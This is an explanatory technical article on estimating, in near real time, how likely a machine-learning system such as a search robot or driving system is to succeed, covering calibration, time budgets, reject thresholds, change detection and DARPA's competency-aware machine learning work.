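# Near real-time competency assessment for machine-learning systems used by people

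## What it means to assess a system's competency while someone is using it

A competency assessment is an estimate of how likely a machine-learning system is to do a given task to a stated standard under given conditions. The system itself or a separate component may produce the estimate. Ordinary testing yields such estimates before anyone uses the system, but people who rely on a robot, a driving system or a diagnostic program often need one while using it, when they must decide whether to accept an output, take over or ask for help.

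*Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) describes an imagined mission in which people and robots search a disaster zone for the wounded. The person in charge knows that a robot can search buildings and avoid obstacles, but not whether it will get through the rubble into one partly collapsed building. If the robot were already inside when the floor ahead turned to loose debris and the wall beside it started to give way, the operator would have a few seconds to send it on, stop it or steer it by hand. An assessment would be useless then if it took a minute, or if it described only how the robot does on floors in general.

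### A probability under stated conditions

What the operator needs is a conditional probability:

P(outcome meets the standard | system, task, conditions)

The number means little until someone has specified each of these terms. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) defines the standard as a benchmark that an evaluator chooses, such as a delivery time, a minimum rate of successful runs or a tolerable share of damaged goods. The conditions, which it calls "context", include the hardware, the terrain, the weather and anything else outside the software that affects the result. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022), an obstacle-detection study, combines a standard and a condition: "when sunny, 99% of obstacles must be detected in time to avoid them".

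Israelsen and colleagues define competency assessment more loosely, as the degree to which a system can reach the desired outcomes. A probability has the advantage that somebody can later check it against what happened. (Some roboticists write "proficiency" for the same thing.)

An average test score does not measure how competent a system is while someone is using it. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers sent the search robot across test floors 1,000 times and counted each crossing within a minute as a success.

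| Floor | Runs | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 900 | 882 | 18 | 98% |
| Rubble | 100 | 68 | 32 | 68% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

The headline score of 95% is accurate overall, but it is 27 points too high for an operator whose robot is facing rubble. The score also depends on how many runs the engineers made on each floor. If they had split the runs equally, the same robot would have scored 83%. *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020) describes a real robot whose competence also varied by location. It was competent in corridors but not in lab rooms.

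Narrower conditions bring the estimate closer to the operator's question, but they leave less evidence to support it. Sixty-eight successes in 100 runs give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 77%, and if the operator adds "wet" and "dark" to the description, there may be no comparable runs. *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), a statement from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), gives the example of a rider who must choose between two self-driving cars at night in the rain. One can tell a person from an object with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other is 99% accurate but has done so fewer than 100 times. The second car's few runs may not have included similar rain, which is a better reason to doubt it than sampling error, since even one failure in 99 runs gives an interval that starts at about 94%.

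### Outputs, situations and whole tasks

Accuracy at telling people from objects measures how often the system labels an image correctly, so neither car's figure is the chance of a safe trip. Researchers on driving systems often use "competence monitoring" to mean checking individual outputs in this way. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes it as assessing the reliability and accuracy of a model's predictions in real time.

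An assessment of the current situation instead checks whether conditions resemble those in which the system has done well. One common technique is out-of-distribution detection, which tests whether an input is unlike the system's training data. *What Did I Learn?* treats it as closely related to competency estimation because neural networks tend to do worse on such inputs. But the search robot may cross an unfamiliar floor without trouble, and 18 of its 50 failures happened on firm ground.

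The chance of completing a whole task also differs from the chance that any one step succeeds. If reaching a room takes ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success, the robot gets there about 60% of the time. Errors do not always affect the outcome, since the next camera frame can correct a wrong label before the robot acts on it. If a display shows a percentage without indicating what it refers to, the operator may mistake confidence in a label for confidence in the whole task.

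Assessments differ in timing as well. Frasca and colleagues, following a funding call from the US Office of Naval Research, distinguish assessment before, during and after a task. Israelsen and colleagues illustrate all of them with a delivery truck that has to evade a gang of thieves:

- Before the run, a dispatcher uses the assessment to decide whether to send the truck.
- During the run, news of a closed road calls for a fresh estimate while there is still time to change the plan.
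- After the run, the record helps to decide whether the software or hardware needs an upgrade.

A computer can do the work for an assessment well before someone reads it. Engineers finish up-front analysis, such as testing, simulation or training an estimator, before the system is used. Online inference is computation on the case at hand. The dispatcher's estimate may take a fraction of a second to look up but months of simulation to produce. Most practical systems use both kinds of work. For example, *iAm.md* (2026), a method for robot self-assessment, combines a stored map with live evidence.

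Israelsen and colleagues point out that stored results become outdated when the environment changes. The search robot's 98% was a sound estimate until the floor changed. Constantly recomputing everything would avoid this but require more computation. One of their remedies is to start a new assessment only when events differ significantly from the earlier assessment's predictions.

### Soon enough

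A hard real-time system, such as an airbag controller, must meet every deadline, and a late answer counts as a failure even if it is correct. A near real-time system normally produces its result soon enough to affect the decision at hand, but is not guaranteed to do so every time. For example, an assessment that usually reaches the search operator within a second but occasionally takes four is near real-time. Such an assessment would be unsafe as the only trigger for an emergency stop.

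Speed has two measures that are easy to confuse, latency and throughput. Latency is the time between receiving an input and producing its result, while throughput is the number of inputs a component handles per second. Suppose a component collects 50 camera frames over one second, then processes them as a batch over the next second while collecting another 50. Its throughput is 50 frames a second, so it keeps up with the camera indefinitely. Yet the result for the first frame of each batch arrives two seconds after the frame, a delay the operator cannot learn from a vendor's throughput figure. In that time, a robot moving at a metre a second travels two metres further into the rubble.

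Low latency is not sufficient either. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) argues that a competency signal must be a leading indicator, one that flags trouble before reliability falls. A monitor that reacts within a millisecond to the robot's wheels sinking still gives no advance warning.

### Checking the assessment itself

An assessment can be wrong even when it is confident, so Israelsen and colleagues separate a system's perceived competency from its actual competency. Several measures compare the two, and each detects something the others miss. The search robot's 1,000 runs and two imaginary displays can illustrate all of these measures. The plain display always shows a 95% chance of success, while the floor-aware display shows 98% on firm ground and 68% on rubble.

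**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the cases given an 80% chance of success, about 80% should succeed. Both displays are calibrated. The plain one always shows 95%, and the robot succeeds in 95% of all runs, so the display is perfectly calibrated over those runs. But it doesn't help the operator in front of the rubble, so calibration alone is a weak reason to recommend a display.

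**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given for case i, oᵢ is its result and N is the number of cases. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the robot succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Over the 1,000 runs, the plain display scores 0.048 and the floor-aware display 0.039. The gap is small because nine runs in ten were on firm ground, where the displays nearly agree. On rubble alone, the scores are 0.29 and 0.22. Israelsen and colleagues add that a good Brier score does not mean the system does its task well. For example, a display that always shows 0% for a robot that always fails would score 0.

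**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks failures above successes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. The robot's 50 failures and 950 successes make 47,500 pairs. The floor-aware display ranks 28,224 of them correctly (failure on rubble, success on firm ground) and ties on 18,052, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. The plain display ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration. Halving every probability on the floor-aware display would make the probabilities badly wrong but leave the AUROC at 0.78.

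**False alarms and misses** arise once someone sets a threshold for warnings. A false alarm is a warning of low competency in a case that the system would have handled correctly, and a miss is a failure without a warning. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes the same distinction for an emergency-braking system, between an unnecessary alert and a required alert that was never issued. If the floor-aware display sounds an alarm on all rubble, it gives 100 alarms, catches 32 failures and misses 18. The other 68 alarms are false, even though the probabilities behind them are perfectly calibrated.

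Whether that is tolerable depends partly on what the false alarms are compared with. Those 68 false alarms are 68% of all warnings but only 7% of the runs that went well, and a developer can truthfully quote either figure. Developers also cannot simply count false alarms in records from real use, because when the operator heeds a warning and takes over, nobody learns whether the robot would have got across.

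*Evidence of Absence* (2026) reports on a system that listens for approaching vehicles that are still out of sight. It warns of hazards rather than low competency, but the same measures apply. An earlier acoustic method detected every hidden approach, on average 2.29 seconds before the vehicle came into view, but gave 350 false alarms per hazard-free hour. The new system detected 88% of approaches, with a mean lead of 1.69 seconds and 107 false alarms per hazard-free hour. The false alarm rate for the new system is a rough estimate, with an interval from 19 to 214, because the recordings held only about six minutes without a hazard.

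The warning was most reliable in the last second before the hidden vehicle appeared, when there was the least time to act on it. The system's AUROC was 0.92 in that second, compared with 0.70 over the whole period in which the vehicle was hidden.

### Where the requirement came from

This work began with "machine self-confidence," a term Hutchins and colleagues coined in 2015 for hand-coded indicators that alert users to gaps in a system's perception and decision-making. In *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018), Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues had the system compute its own self-confidence, as an estimate of its ability to reach its goals given the uncertainty in its knowledge, state and reasoning.

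DARPA turned the idea into a research programme, Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML). In January 2019 it said that autonomous systems could not give real-time feedback when a change in weather or lighting altered their competency. DSIAC's *How's My Driving?* (2019) dates the formal call to 19 February. In the call, as transcribed in StratML's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, DARPA argued that conventional verification and validation had become "increasingly unrealistic for end users" because learning systems and the places where they operate are so complex. It wanted systems to describe their own competency in terms an operator could grasp quickly.

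According to Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust*, the programme wanted this information to help operators choose the right system for a task, and to alert them in real time when the task moves outside the system's competency and they need to step in. An estimate for planning can take hours and cover a range of expected conditions, but an alert must reflect current conditions and be noticed by an operator who is also attending to other things.

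SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging and BAE Systems won contracts totalling $20.9 million in September and October 2019, according to *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. The plan was three years of research and one year of demonstrations on military platforms. BAE told Avionics International that its software compared live sensor data with a memory of past conditions and alerted the operator when the difference was statistically significant. DARPA's *CAML* page now lists the programme as complete.

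Israelsen and colleagues list four measures by which the programme judged such assessments. Coverage is whether the assessment captures every influence on competency, and correctness is whether it gets the effect of each influence right. Fidelity is the accuracy of the predicted competency levels, which Planer and Sierchio measured with the Brier score. Reliability is whether the system keeps to its stated level. None of the four covers how long an assessment takes to reach the operator, or whether it improves the operator's decisions.

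## Theory: how much time there is and what an assessment is worth

An accurate assessment is no help if it arrives too late, or if waiting for it does more harm than the mistakes it prevents. Engineers can work out both limits with simple arithmetic before they build anything. Predicting how soon anyone will notice a change in a system's competency is harder, because the evidence comes in one case at a time.

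### The time budget

The time budget is the period between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which acting still helps. Five steps have to fit into it:

sensing + assessing + displaying + human response + action ≤ time available

Suppose software is driving a car at 25 metres a second (90 km/h) and the sensors first detect a hazard 150 metres ahead. The car will reach the hazard in 6 seconds. If the driver needs 3 seconds to take over and the manoeuvre takes 2, one second remains for sensing, assessing and displaying combined. The 3 seconds is an assumption, since measured response times vary widely.

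Small changes in speed or sensor range can use up that second. At 30 metres a second, the car covers the same distance in 5 seconds, which leaves no time for the assessment. If fog cuts the sensors' range to 120 metres at the original speed, the car has 4.8 seconds, which is less than the driver and the manoeuvre take together. Faster assessment software would not help in either case. The designers would have to slow the car, extend the sensors' range or warn the driver about the fog.

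A monitor also uses more of the time budget than its processing time suggests. Suppose it runs every half second and takes 0.3 seconds. If a hazard appears just after one run has started, only the next run can detect it, so the result can come 0.8 seconds late. If the designers require three low readings in a row, to stop the warning from flickering, the delay can reach 1.8 seconds. Under the same rule, a cruder monitor that runs ten times a second and takes 0.05 seconds would need at most 0.35 seconds, so it is the only one of the two that fits the budget.

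Average times are a poor basis for the time budget. If one driver in ten needs 4.5 seconds to take over, that driver runs out of time even if the assessment is instant. Designers therefore have to choose what share of cases must fit the budget, and plan for slow responses. They can sometimes save time by overlapping the steps. For example, the car could sound a soft alert after a quick check and finish a slower assessment while the driver looks up, although this would produce more false alarms.

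The same inequality applies on a hospital ward, with very different numbers. Suppose a program recalculates every patient's risk once an hour, and treatment must start within four hours of the first signs of deterioration. Staff may take two hours to see a warning and decide on treatment, and another half hour to prepare it. The next calculation may be an hour away, which leaves half an hour for computing.

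A five-minute calculation fits easily in the time available. The ward would gain more from running it every half hour, which would save up to thirty minutes, than from cutting it to one second, which would save less than five.

### What the assessment saves

Suppose a person can either rely on a system's output or do the task by hand. Relying on a wrong output costs 100 units, doing the task by hand costs 10, and relying on a correct output costs nothing. The system's output is wrong in 5% of cases. Always relying on it costs an average of 5 units per case, which is less than the cost of working by hand, so without an assessment the person should rely on the system.

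Now add an assessment that flags 10% of cases, of which 40% would fail. The person does the flagged cases by hand. In every 100 cases, the flags catch four of the five failures and leave one among the other 90, a failure rate of 1.1%. The average cost per case becomes:

0.10 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 2

The assessment reduces the loss by 3 units a case. If each second of waiting adds a loss of 0.5 units, the assessment is worth waiting for only if it takes less than 6 seconds. A perfect assessment, which flagged every failure and nothing else, would reduce the loss to 0.5 units a case. That would save 4.5 units, so no assessment of this system is worth waiting more than 9 seconds for.

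More generally, if relying is the better default, the saving per case before any cost of delay is:

saving = q × (r × C_wrong − C_hand)

Here q is the share of cases flagged, r is the failure rate among them, C_wrong is the cost of wrongly relying on the system and C_hand is the cost of doing the task by hand. The saving is positive whenever r exceeds C_hand / C_wrong, which is 10% in the example, so flagging would still produce a saving if almost nine warnings in ten were false. By this measure, the search robot's alarms on rubble would be well worth having even though 68% of them were false. However, the formula leaves out that people may start to ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

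It also assumes that somebody knows the costs. Suppose wrongly relying could cost anywhere from 30 to 300 units. At 30, always relying costs 1.5 units a case and using the assessment costs 1.3, so the assessment is worth a wait of only 0.4 seconds. At 300, always relying would cost 15, so without the assessment the person would do everything by hand, at a cost of 10. The assessment would cut that to 4 and justify a wait of 12 seconds. Tenfold uncertainty about the cost of wrongly relying therefore leads to thirtyfold uncertainty about the acceptable delay.

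These limits also depend on how many cases have to wait. Suppose an almost instant check could clear 70% of cases, and the slow assessment ran only on the other 30% but still flagged the same ones. Each second the slow assessment took would then lose an average of 0.15 units per case, and the assessment would be worth running if it took up to 20 seconds. This is the economic argument for event-triggered assessment, in which a quick check runs constantly and decides when to start a slow one.

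Treating every second of delay as equally harmful suits office work better than driving. In driving, a delay does almost no harm until it uses up the driver's spare time, after which it may be fatal.

### When to hand over a case

Many assessments produce a probability, so someone still has to decide how high the risk must be before a person takes over. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimum rule for pattern-recognition systems that can "reject" a case, or decline to classify it. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state that under this rule the system rejects a case when its probability of error exceeds 1 − t, where t depends on the relative losses from errors and rejections. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* expresses the same idea directly in terms of losses, with the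 classifier abstaining when the expected loss from predicting exceeds the loss from rejecting.

In the example, relying on an output with failure probability p costs 100p on average, and doing the task by hand costs 10. The person should therefore take over when:

p > C_hand / C_wrong = 10%

The time already spent waiting for the assessment does not affect this threshold, because the person has lost it either way.

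Suppose the assessment gives 80% of cases a failure probability of 0.5%, another 10% of cases a probability of 6%, and the last 10% a probability of 40%. If those probabilities are right, the system fails in 5% of cases overall, as before. The costs per case are:

| Cases done by hand | Share of all cases | Remaining failures, as a share of all cases | Cost if handwork costs 10 | Cost if handwork costs 5 |
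|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| The 40% group | 10% | 1% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| The 40% and 6% groups | 20% | 0.4% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| All | 100% | 0% | 10.0 | 5.0 |

When the penalty for handwork is 10, the person should take over only the riskiest group. When it is 5, the threshold drops to 5% and the person should take over the middle group too. The right threshold can therefore change during a working day. Staff who are busy in the morning and free in the afternoon should use a lower threshold in the afternoon.

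Hellman and Raviv also derive a limit on the extra work. The share of cases that the rule rejects cannot exceed the overall error rate divided by 1 − t. With a 5% failure rate and a 10% threshold on failure probability, the limit is half of all cases. Every rejected case has more than a 10% chance of failing, so if the rule rejected more than half, the system would fail in more than 5% of cases overall. Hellman and Raviv prove this for a choice between two classes, but the argument works for any calibrated failure probability. If a display with this threshold rejects 60% of cases over a long period, either it overstates the risk or the system now fails more than 5% of the time.

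According to Chow's abstract, one can calculate the error rate directly from the reject function, which describes how the share of rejected cases varies with the threshold. In the table, for instance, handing over only the riskiest group leaves failures in 80% × 0.5% + 10% × 6% = 1% of cases. This calculation requires no observed outcomes, but its result is only as accurate as the stated probabilities.

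Chow's rule also depends on calibration. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate. Suppose the assessment reports a tenth of the true risk, which leaves its AUROC unchanged. The riskiest cases now show 4%, so none reaches the 10% threshold, and the loss goes back up to 5 units a case.

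Lowering the threshold to 1% would fix an error that is the same everywhere. But if the system is overconfident about pedestrians and underconfident about cyclists, no single threshold is right for both. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class. To set them well, engineers need enough cases with known outcomes in every class, and these may be hard to get for rare classes.

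### When to stop computing

Many methods give a rough estimate quickly and then improve it, rather than producing a single result all at once, as assumed so far. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz (1987) discussed how a system could weigh the benefit of more computation against the drawbacks of acting on a partial result. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989) defined the "expected value of computation" and applied it in a high-stakes medical domain. Russell and Wefald later developed a similar measure, the "value of computation", for choosing which calculation to run next.

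In the terms of the example:

value of computing further = expected cost of deciding now − expected cost of deciding later − cost of the delay

More computation has value only if it might change the decision. Suppose another round of computing would move each estimate up or down, with equal probability, and the threshold is still 10%:

| Failure probability now | After more computing | Expected cost of deciding now | Expected cost of deciding later | Gain before delay |
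|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% or 1.5% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8% | 2% or 14% | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 40% | 30% or 50% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Whatever the result of the computation, the person will rely on the system in the first case and take over in the last, so even a tenth of a second would be wasted on either. The middle case justifies a wait of up to 4 seconds at 0.5 units a second. A fixed time limit for every case would be too long for the clear ones and may be too short for the doubtful ones.

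One way to recognise a clear case is to calculate bounds. *Bounded Conditioning*, by Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper, describes a method for calculating upper and lower bounds on a probability in a belief network, a graph of variables and the probabilistic links between them. The bounds get steadily closer as the computation continues, until they meet at the exact answer.

Suppose a person can rely on the system if its probability of failure is below 10%. After 0.2 seconds, the probability is known to lie between 3% and 30%, so the decision is still open because the bounds are on both sides of the threshold. After 0.8 seconds, the bounds have narrowed to 5% and 9%, and the person can rely on the system because the exact answer must be below 10%.

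Anytime algorithms give better results the longer they run. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to control systems built from several of them. Repeated simulation is a simple example. Suppose a computer simulates 50 rubble crossings a second and the robot's true chance of failure is 10%. The standard error of the estimate is 6 percentage points after half a second, 3 points after 2 seconds and 1.5 points after 8 seconds. Each halving of the error takes four times as long, but every second of delay does the same harm, so the improvement soon stops justifying the wait.

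Some of these algorithms need their running time set in advance. They would suit the ward, where the schedule is fixed. The search operator may need an answer at any moment and should have an interruptible algorithm, which keeps its best estimate so far ready for use.

Deciding when to stop also takes time. Hansen and Zilberstein (1996) developed a technique for monitoring an anytime algorithm while it runs. It accounts for how unpredictable the algorithm's progress is, how the value of a solution changes with time, how accurately the current solution's quality can be estimated, and how much time the monitoring takes. For example, if monitoring takes 0.1 seconds before each 0.1 seconds of computation, it doubles the delay.

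Engineers can do part of this work before the system is used. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* describes how analyzing the progress of earlier computations offline can guide decisions in real time. If engineers have measured how quickly estimates usually improve, the system can look up a sensible stopping time instead of calculating one.

Up-front analysis adds no waiting time for the user, but it still uses resources. Suppose a set of simulations uses 30,000 units of resources and produces a lookup table that saves 3 units per case. Spread over 100,000 cases, the simulations use 0.3 units per case, well below the saving. But if conditions change after 10,000 cases and the engineers have to start again, the simulations have used 3 units per case, which cancels the saving. Worse, people may keep using the old table because nobody has noticed the change.

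### How soon anyone can notice a change

Suppose a system's failure rate jumps from 5% to 20%, and the only evidence is its record of successes and failures. A single failure means little, because the system already failed in about one case in 20. Someone who reacts to every cluster of failures will raise many false alarms, but waiting for certainty will let many failures through. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection.

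According to Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, early control charts compared only the latest measurement with fixed limits, which could make them slow to detect small changes. In 1954 Page proposed adding up the evidence instead. His cumulative sum method, CuSum, works as follows in this example:

1. Give each case a score, the natural logarithm of its probability under the new failure rate divided by its probability under the old one. A failure scores ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39, and a success scores ln(0.80/0.95) = −0.17.
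2. Add the score to a running total, and reset the total to zero whenever it becomes negative.
3. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

About eight successes cancel one failure. At the old failure rate the average score is −0.09, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At the new rate the average score is +0.14, so the total climbs. A threshold of ln(10,000), or 9.2, ensures an average of at least 10,000 cases between false alarms. Seven failures in a row would reach the threshold, and so would a longer run with some successes mixed in.

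The average climb of 0.14 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D. It measures how much evidence a typical case provides that the new rate has replaced the old one:

D = 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.05) + 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.95) ≈ 0.14

Dividing the threshold by the average climb gives the approximate delay:

delay ≈ ln(mean cases between false alarms) / D = 9.21 / 0.14 ≈ 66 cases

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, studied how far any rule could improve on this. His measure was the worst-case delay over all possible times of the change and all possible histories before it. CuSum is asymptotically optimal by this measure, meaning that its worst-case delay gets proportionally closer to the shortest possible one as false alarms become rarer. Moustakides, in *Optimality of the CUSUM Procedure in Continuous Time*, cites his 1986 proof that CuSum is optimal by Lorden's measure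 when cases are independent and both distributions are known.

The 66 cases are not a strict minimum. The formula becomes accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare, and a fuller approximation for this example gives about 42. The threshold of 9.2 is higher than it needs to be, since a lower one would already keep false alarms down to one in 10,000 cases. The formula is still useful for comparing situations:

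| Failure rate rises from 5% to | Approximate delay in cases | At one case a second | At 20 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 446 | 7 minutes | 22 days |
| 20% | 66 | 1 minute | 3 days |
| 50% | 11 | 11 seconds | half a day |

The delay depends heavily on the size of the change. In an example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, the average of a noisy signal shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation. The change is invisible on a plot, and a related detection method takes about 500 samples to find it.

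Each row of the table also assumes that the engineers guessed the new failure rate correctly when they set the scores. If they prepared for 20% and the rate rises to only 10%, the average score is still slightly negative, so the total keeps falling back towards zero and the alarm may not sound for a very long time.

Reducing false alarms adds much less delay. Making them ten times rarer adds only about 16 cases to the delay when the failure rate rises to 20%. This helps fast systems. At one case a second, one false alarm per 10,000 cases means one every 2.8 hours, and reducing that to one a month would lengthen the delay by about 40 seconds. At 20 cases a day, the original setting already gives only one false alarm every 500 days.

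A faster computer would hardly shorten any of these delays, because updating the total takes almost no time and the rest is spent waiting for cases and their outcomes. Over the 66 cases the system fails about 13 times, compared with about three at the old rate.

The delay also grows if outcomes arrive late or never. If a ward learns only after two days whether a prediction was correct, a delay of about three days becomes more than five. If staff record only half of the outcomes, chosen at random, the system must handle twice as many cases before the alarm sounds. Handing over risky cases may lengthen the delay even more, since it removes from the record the cases most likely to reveal a change.

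Engineers can get an earlier warning by monitoring the conditions instead of the outcomes. Suppose rain shifts some measure of image quality by three standard deviations. The divergence is then 4.5, and about two independent readings are enough to detect the shift. Successive camera frames are rarely independent, so detection may take more than two. The warning may also be a false alarm, since rain does not always make the system fail.

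Knowing when changes are likely also helps. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a Bayesian version of the problem, due to Shiryaev, in which the change has a fixed probability ρ of happening at each step:

delay ≈ |ln α| / (|ln(1 − ρ)| + D)

α is the probability that an alarm comes before any change. With α at 1% and the same rise to a 20% failure rate, the formula gives about 31 cases if ρ is 1%. If a weather forecast justifies raising ρ to 20%, the number falls to about 13, and the forecast contributes more than the outcomes do.

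Huang and Veeravalli (2025) caution that the usual measures of delay and false alarms may not be appropriate in many practical settings. Averages can mislead someone planning a single shift. If false alarms are 10,000 cases apart on average, the chance of at least one false alarm in a shift of 1,000 cases is roughly 10%. A designer also can't determine from an average delay of 66 cases how often the alarm will come after the time budget has run out.

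## Measured costs of assessing perception and driving models before and during use

Assessing an image classifier can take hours of computing or less than a millisecond, depending on the method. The work that remains when an image arrives is the part that matters to the person using the system.

### Reliability looked up by condition

The cheapest assessment during use is a table that engineers have already filled in, such as the search robot's success rates on firm ground and rubble. To turn the table into an overall failure rate, they also need to know how often the system will meet each condition, which software engineers call its operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, treat the profile as a probability distribution over every input the system may receive. They divide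 the inputs into small cells and calculate the chance that a classifier mislabels the next one:

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the chance of a wrong label within that cell. With two cells, firm ground and rubble, the search robot's failure rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%.

Images need far more cells. Dong and colleagues make each cell so small that every input in it should have the same correct label. They estimate the profile from collected data, then sample inputs from each cell and count the classifier's errors. In a toy problem with 62,500 cells, each cell took 0.04 seconds, or about 42 minutes in total. With CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, each cell took 6.74 seconds, and they assessed a random sample because there were too many cells to cover. At that rate, 1,000 cells would take nearly two hours.

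The method is weakest where data are missing. A cell without collected examples has no known correct label, so Dong and colleagues use the label the classifier predicts most often there. A classifier that gave the same wrong label throughout the cell would appear to make no errors. In the toy problem, the estimated failure rate was 0.49%, compared with 1.8% on an ordinary test set. They attribute the low estimate to the classifier's robustness to small changes in its input, but using the classifier's own predictions as labels may also have contributed.

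A table can become outdated in two ways, and one takes much less work to fix. If the search team moves to a district where half the floors are rubble, the robot's overall failure rate rises from 5% to 17%, but the rate for each type of floor is still correct, so engineers only have to change how those rates are weighted. If the robot's camera deteriorates, the rates are wrong and somebody has to repeat the tests, or the simulations if the table came from simulating whole tasks.

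Even the original weights may be wrong. Dong and colleagues assume that the collected data represent future use, but they acknowledge that this may not hold, because developers often collect similar amounts of data for every category, regardless of how often each one occurs in practice.

Redoing the work every time something changes can also be a mistake. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, weigh the cost of retraining against the cost of errors from an ageing model. Over T periods, they prove that the cheapest schedule includes at most this many retrainings:

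T − √(α / L)

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every case in a period wrong, and L is the largest difference in error rate between one period's model and the next. If one retraining costs as much as getting every case wrong for a month and a half, and the error rates of successive monthly models differ by at most one percentage point, the limit for a year is 12 − √150, which is below zero, so the engineers should not retrain the model. The same reasoning applies to a stored table of failure rates, although Regol and colleagues did not study one. They found that methods that retrain after every detected shift retrain far too often when retraining is expensive.

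### Conditions found by software

Somebody has to choose the conditions in such a table, and the designers may overlook an important one. Planer and Sierchio, at BAE Systems, had software find them instead:

1. They generated 80,000 images in a simulator, in conditions that included rain, snow, dusk and night. They used half of the images to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to estimate the distance to obstacles. An obstacle within 8 metres required a manoeuvre.
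2. They measured the network's errors and recorded which of its internal units were active for each image. They grouped similar patterns of activity together and called each group a "strategy".
3. They fitted a topic model, a statistical method best known for sorting documents by theme. It described each image as a mixture of conditions, in the way that a newspaper article can be partly about sport and partly about money. They included the errors and strategies in the fitting, so that the model would pick out conditions that affect competency.
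4. They trained further models to predict the network's performance and strategy from the mixture.

All of this happens before use. When a new image arrives, the software only needs to work out the image's mixture of conditions and run the predictors. It can also compare the predicted strategy with the one the network actually uses. If the network responds to a dark image with a strategy it normally uses only in sunshine, its answer is suspect.

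BAE told Avionics International that in live use its software needs only the sensor data and no access to the network. This makes the software easier to add to an existing system, but presumably also means it cannot make that comparison. BAE also said that a year of video at 55 megabytes a second, which is about 1,700 terabytes, would take up less than 2 terabytes in the software's memory.

Planer and Sierchio report results for three of the DARPA programme's four measures:

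| Measure | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the software identified the conditions that affect competency | Above 95% |
| Correctness | How often it predicted the right strategy | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for a distribution of likely strategies |
| Fidelity | How well its performance estimates matched the results | 80% with a short summary of conditions, 99% with the full description |
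| Reliability | How often the network met the operator's requirements | No figure |

The fidelity scores are hard to interpret because Planer and Sierchio based them on the Brier score, for which lower is better, without explaining how they converted it into a percentage. If they subtracted it from 100%, the search robot's plain display, which always shows a 95% chance of success, would score about 95%. A fidelity of 99% could therefore be less impressive than it looks, and 80% could be worse than the score of a display that never changes.

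The higher score also depends on a description that an operator may not understand. Babko-Malaya, Planer and Li (2023) acknowledge in *Assigning semantic meaning to machine derived competency controlling topics* that the conditions do not map directly onto human concepts, which limits their usefulness. They discuss ways to label the conditions automatically.

Planer and Sierchio say that real-time competency assessments improve reliability. But they do not report latency or name the computer they used, so readers cannot tell whether the assessment would run fast enough for a driver. They also do not compare the car's reliability with and without the assessment.

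### Counting similar scenes

*What Did I Learn?*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, starts with conditions that people can already understand. It represents each driving scene as a graph, in which the nodes are lanes, crossings, vehicles and other objects, and the links show how they are related. A database query then checks which of nine patterns the scene contains, such as entering a roundabout or following another vehicle. The measure of competence is:

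competence = coverage × (1 − complexity)

Coverage is the number of training scenes with the same combination of patterns, divided by a number n that the designers consider sufficient, and capped at 1. Complexity is the average of three scores between 0 and 1, for the variety of things in the scene, the number of obstacles, and the speed and closeness of traffic.

If n is 2,000 and the training data contain 1,500 scenes of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing behind another vehicle, coverage for that type of scene is 0.75. If the complexity scores are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, their average is 0.3, and competence is 0.75 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.53. For a car entering a roundabout, competence could not exceed 0.07, however simple the scene was, because the study's Singapore data contained only 130 such scenes.

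The 0.53 is a score, not a probability of success, and each part of it has problems. The scenes are half a second apart, so 1,500 of them could come from less than 13 minutes of driving. The traffic formula gives little weight to the distance to a car directly ahead. If distances are in metres, a car 3 metres ahead adds only 5% more complexity than one 50 metres ahead.

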